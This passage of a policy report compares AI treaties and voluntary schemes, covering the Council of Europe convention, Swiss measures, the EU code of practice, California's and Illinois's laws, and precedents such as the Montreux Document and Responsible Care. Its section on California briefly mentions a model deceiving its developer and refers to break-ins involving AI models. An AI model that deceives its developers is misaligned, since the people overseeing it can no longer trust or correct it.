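The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public bodies and the companies working on their behalf, because Congress was still debating how to regulate private AI. Canada, Japan and the UK backed the American position, which mostly prevailed.

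Each state must "address" the risks that private companies create, either by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

Only three parties had filed a declaration on companies by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them.

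A member that did nothing about companies would be in breach of the convention, so Hoxtell slightly overstates the case in describing most private activity as exempt. Such a breach would be hard to prove, though, because the convention does not define "appropriate". Opinio Juris warns that unclear rules on companies make the law less predictable, which is a serious weakness when companies develop and deploy so much of the technology.

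### Who would check compliance

Once the convention is in force, its members will meet in a Conference of the Parties. They can recommend how to interpret the text, consider amendments and help settle disputes amicably. Within two years of joining, each member must report on how it applies the convention to public bodies and companies.

The conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out. Members must also have independent national bodies with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. These bodies will probably matter more than the conference, because they could investigate a particular ministry or company.

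Abbott and colleagues compare legal rules by their degree of obligation, precision and delegation. The convention would rank high on obligation and low on the other two. The developers' pledge in Seoul has no legal force but is more precise. It is much easier to tell whether a developer has published a safety framework than whether a state has taken "appropriate" measures.

### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

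By 23 October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the convention. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The convention is therefore not in force.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month, according to the Council of Europe. Even if the four missing ratifications had all arrived on 23 October 2026, the convention would not have bound anyone until 1 February 2027.

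The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. It signed on behalf of its 27 members, none of which has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK.

Few governments have ratified the convention. Portfolio reports an explanation from Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls it "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting human rights as soon as it signs, while ratifying takes far more work at home. Some governments may also be wary of a conference whose interpretations could limit their choices while competitors accept no such limits.

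This explanation is plausible, but two years is not unusually slow for a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took more than ten years to enter into force. The delay matters more in AI, because developers will have released several generations of models before the conference first meets.

### Has the convention changed any national law?

The convention is not known to have led to any enacted change in national law. The EU's ratification is no exception, because the EU relies mainly on the AI Act to carry out the convention, and the Act dates from June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EU officials knew during the negotiations that complying with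 the Act would satisfy the convention, so the influence ran mostly from EU law to the treaty.

North Macedonia signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026 but still has to compare its laws with the convention and adapt them, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

#### Switzerland's bill

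Switzerland has a more definite plan. Its government decided in February 2025 to adopt the convention, and Albert Rösti, the minister who is now also preparing the Geneva summit, signed it on 27 March. The government wants to amend laws sector by sector where it can and limit general rules to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, according to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat will KI-Konventionen des Europarates übernehmen*.

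The Federal Office of Justice is responsible for drafting the bill. The Swiss Federal Chancellery says the bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, and should be ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. The government still has to revise the draft after the consultation, parliament has to pass it, and voters can demand a referendum.

Ratification was still under discussion in September 2026, when ETH Zurich and the Council of Europe marked the convention's second anniversary. The programme, the Council of Europe's *Trustworthy AI for Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law* (2026), included a session on what ratification would mean in practice and what steps it would require. The head of the Federal Office of Justice was among the speakers.

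The government is also preparing a plan for non-binding measures, such as voluntary commitments by whole industries. At a meeting of its digital advisory board, most participants supported working on these measures and legislation at the same time, because legislation usually takes several years. PCtipp's *Schweizer Massnahmen zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* reports that the media and energy industries presented ideas for regulating themselves.

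#### The Swiss media code

In 2026 the Swiss media industry presented a code of conduct on AI that refers to the convention, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss media adopts AI code of conduct*. Publishers in the German-, French- and Italian-speaking regions support the code, as do private broadcasters, the public broadcaster SRG and the news agency Keystone-ATS.

Under the code, media companies stay responsible for everything they publish, including what AI helped produce. They must train their staff, respect copyright, protect personal data and take steps against spreading false information. They must also label AI content and explain how they use AI.

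A reader who thinks a newspaper has passed off an AI-generated picture as a photograph can first complain to the newspaper. An independent ombudsman handles serious cases and any the two sides cannot settle. The ombudsman will publish an annual report, and media companies can apply for a certification label.

This soft-law measure is the convention's clearest practical effect in Switzerland so far. Readers can already use the code's complaints procedure, but they gain nothing from the treaty until Switzerland ratifies it and it enters into force. The code's weakness is that the industry wrote its own rules. The ombudsman's annual reports should show how many complaints succeeded and whether any corrections followed, which is more than most voluntary AI arrangements disclose.

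The listed subjects of the bill and the code do not include severe risks from frontier models. The cross-party motions on the Geneva summit come closer to addressing them. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, the motions would have the government work towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and support a network for independent evaluation and verification.

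### Military AI on two tracks

Military AI allows a fairly direct comparison between a treaty and voluntary declarations, because governments have pursued both at the same time. The treaty talks, though, concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, while the declarations cover military uses of AI in general.

#### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and its members can add protocols to cover new weapons. In 2023 the members instructed a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons and report to the review conference in November 2026.

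The expert group, which meets in Geneva, decides by consensus, so a single state can block it. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A large majority in the Assembly therefore does not guarantee progress in the expert group.

The twelve years of talks before the review conference produced guiding principles but no binding rule. Any new protocol the conference may have adopted cannot be binding yet, because a protocol enters into force only six months after 20 states have accepted it.

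#### The summits on responsible military AI

The voluntary track consists of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The latest summit aimed to turn agreed principles into practical measures, according to *Deputy State Secretary for Security Policy attends Summit on Responsible Use* (2026), a press release from Switzerland's security policy office, SEPOS.

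The summits have been much faster than the treaty talks, with a declaration at each meeting, but support has shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first declaration. A similar number backed the second, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

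The two leading military AI powers would not sign even a non-binding text here, although supporters of soft law often argue that it can include states that would refuse a treaty. They may have refused because the declarations had become more specific, in which case their refusal suggests that the text had some content. American policy had also changed since the earlier summits, so the wording may not have been the main problem.

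Switzerland wants discussions on military AI to continue within the UN in Geneva. That would give them a more permanent forum than a series of summits, but it could also bring them under the consensus rule that has slowed the weapons talks.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is the best example of a voluntary practice becoming enforceable. It is a regulation, so it applies directly to companies without each member country having to pass its own version. Since August 2025, developers that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data.

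Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

These duties are general, so Swiss and Bulgarian researchers built COMPL-AI to turn the Act into measurable tests. For general-purpose models, an official code of practice supplies much of the detail. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting from autumn 2024, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others commented. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

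#### Who signed, and why it matters

Developers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign the code. A signatory can show that it obeys the Act by following the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way, which probably means more questions from the Commission.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

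The list differs from the record on the Seoul pledge. Meta had published a safety framework voluntarily but rejected the code, while Mistral signed the code although it had published no framework by December 2025. The code's safety chapter requires developers whose models pose systemic risk to have such a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, so the legal version can be both stricter and less transparent than the voluntary one.

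The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days after a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days before it emailed the Australian agency. A similar breach in Europe would arguably have triggered the deadline, but the report would go to the AI Office and national authorities, so the victim could still have to wait for someone to pass on the warning.

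#### Fines

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €10 billion, Larch, the hypothetical developer, could be fined up to €300 million. No voluntary scheme has a comparable penalty.

The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, after the code's first year. It is not publicly known to have fined any model developer under these rules since then. A careful investigation would normally take longer than a few months, so the lack of fines is weak evidence that developers are complying.

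### What American states now require

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, and states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Practice | When it was voluntary | What the law requires |
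|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Each company in Seoul promised to write one, and eight of 20 had not done so by December 2025 | California: large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| Reporting incidents | The developer decided when and whom to tell | California: 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if lives are in imminent danger |
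| Letting outsiders check | The developer chose what they could examine | Illinois: annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's most important step is to make a company's own framework enforceable. If a company writes in its framework that it will test every new model for the ability to break into hospital networks and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue it. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would have risked only its reputation.

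But Larch still decides what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge to pause. It would have required the company to explain the decision publicly, which Anthropic did anyway.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody, like those at Hugging Face and Medicare, would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

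The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past tests, so the maximum fine would pay for about two days of that work. A large developer might worry more about the lawsuit and the publicity than about the fine. No penalty imposed under the law is publicly known.

#### Illinois's audits

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a company does what its published framework says, which the framework alone cannot show. The requirement is a big change from current practice, since most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed did not even score on internal auditors.

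Auditors may struggle to do the job well by then. Even the best current audits reach only the lowest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define. A yearly audit can also come too late if a developer trains and releases a model between audits. The quality of audits will depend heavily on whether auditors can read internal records, question staff and run the models themselves, which METR and Redwood could do only in part when they investigated OpenAI.

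The audit requirement does not apply until 2028, so it has not yet been enforced. But laws can affect companies before anyone is penalized. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller safety frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. If it is right, the prospect of binding rules got developers to write down more than their voluntary promises had.

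## How have voluntary initiatives and treaties compared in other fields?

In other fields, many treaties and voluntary schemes have had little measurable effect. Both have tended to work better when someone could punish members for breaking the rules. Some voluntary schemes have led to laws, such as Switzerland's rules for private security companies. The main studies compare members of an arrangement with outsiders, or look only at members. None compares a treaty with a voluntary scheme on the same problem, so any overall verdict is partly a matter of judgement.

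### The Montreux Document

Switzerland's closest precedent for its AI work is the Montreux Document on private military and security companies, which do jobs such as guarding embassies and convoys in war zones. Switzerland launched it with the International Committee of the Red Cross, and 17 states finalised it in September 2008. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)* lists the United States, Britain and China among the founders, along with Iraq and Afghanistan, where many of the companies worked. Civil society groups and the industry also took part.

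The Montreux Document restates the duties that states already have under humanitarian and human rights law and adds a list of good practices, but it is not a treaty. States and companies can adopt the practices "that they consider appropriate", according to the text in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux document on pertinent international legal obligations and good practices for states*. A state joins by sending Switzerland a diplomatic note. DCAF, a Geneva organisation that supports the process, provides a template for the note.

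Joining is therefore easy, and 49 states had joined by the end of November 2013, according to the dates in the Swiss FDFA's *Participating States of the Montreux Document*. Growth has since slowed. The FDFA's *The Montreux Document* now lists 61 states and three international organisations: the EU, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

#### The code and its association

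Companies cannot join the Montreux Document, so 58 of them signed a separate code, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, in Geneva in November 2010. The code commits them to respect human rights, vet and train their guards, and deal with complaints.

An association to oversee the code followed in September 2013, with governments, companies and civil society groups sharing the seats on its board. About 700 companies had signed the code by then, but only about 135 became founding members. Signing had required almost nothing of them, whereas members had to pay fees and accept monitoring.

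To become certified, a company first has an independent auditor check it against a recognised management standard. It then gives the association further information on how it handles human rights risks. A villager injured by a guard can complain to the company, which must have a complaints procedure, or to the association. The association can check whether the company's procedure is fair and can suspend or expel the company, but it cannot award damages or prosecute anyone.

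#### What changed

The clearest outcome is a Swiss law on private security services abroad, which took effect in 2015. It requires the companies it covers to join the code and bans them from taking a direct part in hostilities. Switzerland had no federal rules for such companies when Aegis Defence Services, a British security company, set up an office there. A Swiss official says in the FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today* that the resulting debate gave the law extra impetus.

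Few such results are visible elsewhere. In 2013, a critical review by outside experts found "significant and ongoing challenges" in how states were carrying out the document, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shadow Report Launch*. DCAF still sees weak national regulation as the main problem, Swissinfo reports. Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of abuses by these companies, so nobody can say whether the process has reduced those abuses.

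Comparing certified companies with others would not show whether certification improves behavior, because companies choose whether to join. A company that wants contracts from Western governments has good reason to seek certification and might have behaved better even without it. Russia's Wagner Group, which fought in several wars and faced many accusations of atrocities, did not have this incentive.

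The UN has been discussing a possible binding instrument since 2010. According to DCAF, states were still raising basic objections in April 2026, including that some proposals conflicted with their existing obligations. DCAF wants any instrument to build on the Montreux Document and the code, which is sensible but also suits DCAF because it works on both.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The slow UN talks would matter less if treaties usually achieved little. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the broadest attempt to find out, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. More than 250,000 treaties exist, but he told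 Nautilus, a science magazine, that only about 82 of the evaluations gave enough detail for a combined analysis, which ended up covering 53 treaties.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. In these five fields, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

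The result on transparency raises a concern for AI governance, which relies heavily on published reports and frameworks. But the study covers governments, and customers or investors may react more strongly to what a company discloses.

The study is better evidence on whether treaties had a detectable effect than on how much good they did. To compare results on subjects as different as child labour and migration, the team converted them into Z-statistics, which measure how clearly a result stands out from chance, so a small improvement across many countries can score higher than a large one in a few. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, which led countries to phase out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

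#### Which states join

States choose which treaties to join, and this can bias studies of their effects in either direction. A government that already treats prisoners well can ratify a treaty against torture with little change to its behaviour, which makes the treaty look effective. A repressive government may sign for the diplomatic credit, which makes the treaty look useless or even harmful. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that this explains why studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* argues that experiments could supply some of the evidence that is hard to get from observational studies.

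The finding on enforcement has the same weakness. Governments are more willing to accept sanctions in treaties they expect to keep, so adding sanctions to a treaty they intend to ignore might only stop them from joining.

Studies also cast doubt on how much legal force matters. They found the largest effects when a treaty was signed, smaller ones at ratification and none when it entered into force. Hoffman attributes this to the negotiations, which may change what governments regard as normal. But governments may also change their policies before they sign. If most of a treaty's effects come from the negotiations, the Council of Europe's AI convention should already have had much of its effect, yet it is not known to have changed any national law.

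Some benefits of treaties probably don't appear in such statistics. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the World Health Organization's tobacco convention was very important in helping Uruguay defend its tobacco rules before a tribunal. A voluntary code would have carried less weight there.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is one of the best-studied voluntary schemes. The main American chemical industry association started it in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was poor. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that competitors cooperate in such cases because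 the public often blames them all when one company causes a disaster.

Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

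*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked by following 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American law required the plants to report their toxic emissions, so the data did not depend on the scheme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

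Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting for their size and sector. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, and in that test the difference was not statistically significant. The test depends on the few companies that joined or left. King and Lenox are therefore fairly confident that the scheme did not speed up improvement, but less sure that it slowed improvement.

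The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction and credited it to Responsible Care, even though companies outside the scheme did at least as well.

#### Correcting for who joins

Self-selection is a serious problem here too. The scheme would look less effective than it was if companies joined because their plants were unusually hard to clean up, and more effective if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway.

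In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reduced this bias by using differences in membership that had little to do with a plant's own pollution. For example, if local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The researchers compared similar plants inside and outside the scheme and found no reduction in pollution. In their final analysis, which used a larger sample, members' plants produced 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. The method works only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it easier to clean up another.

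The scheme did better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. Members took accidents more seriously, probably in part because an explosion damages the company's own plant and may kill its workers, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

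#### Outside certification

To remedy this, the industry required members to have their work certified by outsiders from 2005, but this does not seem to have helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

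The American nuclear industry's scheme had more success. Operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and King and Lenox cite research that credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice showed its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of punishment may not fully explain its success. The comparison still suggests that audits work better when a bad result has consequences.

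### The Johannesburg partnerships

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. King and Lenox had published their unfavourable results two years earlier.

The summit also launched a programme of voluntary partnerships between governments, companies and civil society groups. Supporters hoped the partnerships would bring new money to development projects. Hale and Mauzerall found in *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally* that most of the money came from governments and less than 1 per cent from the private sector.

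Ten years after the summit, Pattberg, Biermann, Chan and Mert published a review of 340 of these partnerships, which found that more than 60 per cent were inactive, had no observable output or were not doing what they had set out to do. Switzerland's red-teaming network, which has not published a result since its launch, is therefore not unusual.

This review has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether treaties or ordinary aid would have done better on the same problems. The partnerships had also chosen to register with the UN. Some organisers probably wanted publicity more than a project, and others may have done useful work without reporting it, either of which could distort the failure rate.

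*From market multilateralism to governance by goal setting* reports that a UN registry of partnerships still grew from 345 entries in 2009 to almost 4,000 in 2018. Like the growth of that registry, the number of AI initiatives launched since 2023 is weak evidence of what they have achieved.

### Pugwash and the nuclear test ban

Noema compares the AI scientists' dialogues to the Pugwash meetings, which began in 1957. Many people credit those meetings with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

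The best evidence concerns a proposal for detecting underground nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a method because the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviets regarded as a cover for spying. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake sensors that could record explosions without foreign staff. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations.

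This is fairly strong evidence that the scientists influenced what governments discussed, but much weaker evidence that they caused the treaty. Pugwash's most traceable contribution concerned underground tests, which the two governments left out of the ban because they never agreed on how many inspections they needed alongside the sensors.

Governments also had other reasons to act. The Cuban missile crisis took place between the London meeting and Khrushchev's offer, and the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend Pugwash meetings, so Moscow may partly have used them to put forward ideas it already liked. Pugwash probably helped a little, but the historical record cannot show whether the treaty would have failed or come later without it.

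### Do voluntary schemes prepare the way for law or delay it?

Voluntary schemes have both prepared the way for binding rules and delayed them. Supporters say the schemes help participants develop methods and learn to trust one another, while critics say they make further action look unnecessary.

Switzerland's law on security companies is a good example of a voluntary code preparing the way for binding law. The international code already existed, so parliament could require companies to join it instead of writing every rule itself. The government also had authority over companies based in Switzerland, and the arrival of Aegis gave politicians a reason to use that authority. The EU and California likewise based AI rules on existing company practices.

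Preparation is not enough if governments don't want to be bound. Scientists tested international exchanges of earthquake data for years before states adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. A worldwide monitoring network now exists, but the treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Voluntary codes for governments can fail for the same reason. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined the effect in four rich countries of a code on hiring health workers from abroad. Four years after its adoption, most of the people interviewed said the code had led to no significant policy change.

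#### The evidence for delay

Responsible Care provides the best evidence that companies have tried to delay regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of formerly confidential industry documents, which concluded that the scheme was a publicity effort to keep regulation away. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accidents did less harm to other chemical companies after the scheme began. So although the scheme did not reduce members' pollution, it may have protected the industry's reputation, which would make politicians less likely to act.

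Responsible Care did not stop Congress from tightening the Clean Air Act in November 1990, 13 months after the scheme began. The new rules covered toxic emissions from chemical plants. The scheme may have weakened or delayed other laws, but the studies of its results did not test this.

The UN talks on security companies are equally ambiguous. They have produced no treaty in 16 years, and governments that don't want one can cite the Montreux Document and the code as alternatives. But the United States and Britain voted against starting the talks in 2010, so they would probably have resisted a treaty even without these alternatives.

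On this evidence, a voluntary scheme is most likely to lead to law when its rules are precise enough to enforce and a government has the power and a reason to enforce them. It is more likely to delay law when it makes careless companies hard to tell from careful ones and the relevant governments are already reluctant to legislate. Critics are right to worry about the second case, but they have not shown that voluntary schemes generally prevent laws that governments would otherwise have passed.

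### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Researchers could expose Responsible Care's poor results because the law already required chemical plants to report their emissions. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable public record of harm from AI developers, so a voluntary AI scheme could fail in the same way without anyone being able to prove it.

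As customers, governments also have less influence over AI companies than over security contractors. The US State Department is a major buyer of armed protection and can require its contractors to follow the code. AI developers sell to millions of people and businesses, and losing a government contract would hurt most of them less than falling behind a competitor. Competition also makes the nuclear operators a poor model for AI companies, since the operators had much less reason to fear losing customers by sharing a safety problem.

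The Cold War comparison has a different flaw. Governments owned the nuclear weapons that Pugwash scientists discussed, whereas companies own most frontier models. Other countries could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from far away, but no foreign government can reliably tell from a distance what a developer is training. If a scientist persuades a president today, the president still has to regulate the companies, and other countries would have trouble checking the result.

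The step from voluntary practice to law can also be much quicker in AI than it was for security companies. Seven years passed between the Montreux Document and the Swiss law, which is a very long time in AI, but California's law took effect only 20 months after developers made their pledge in Seoul.
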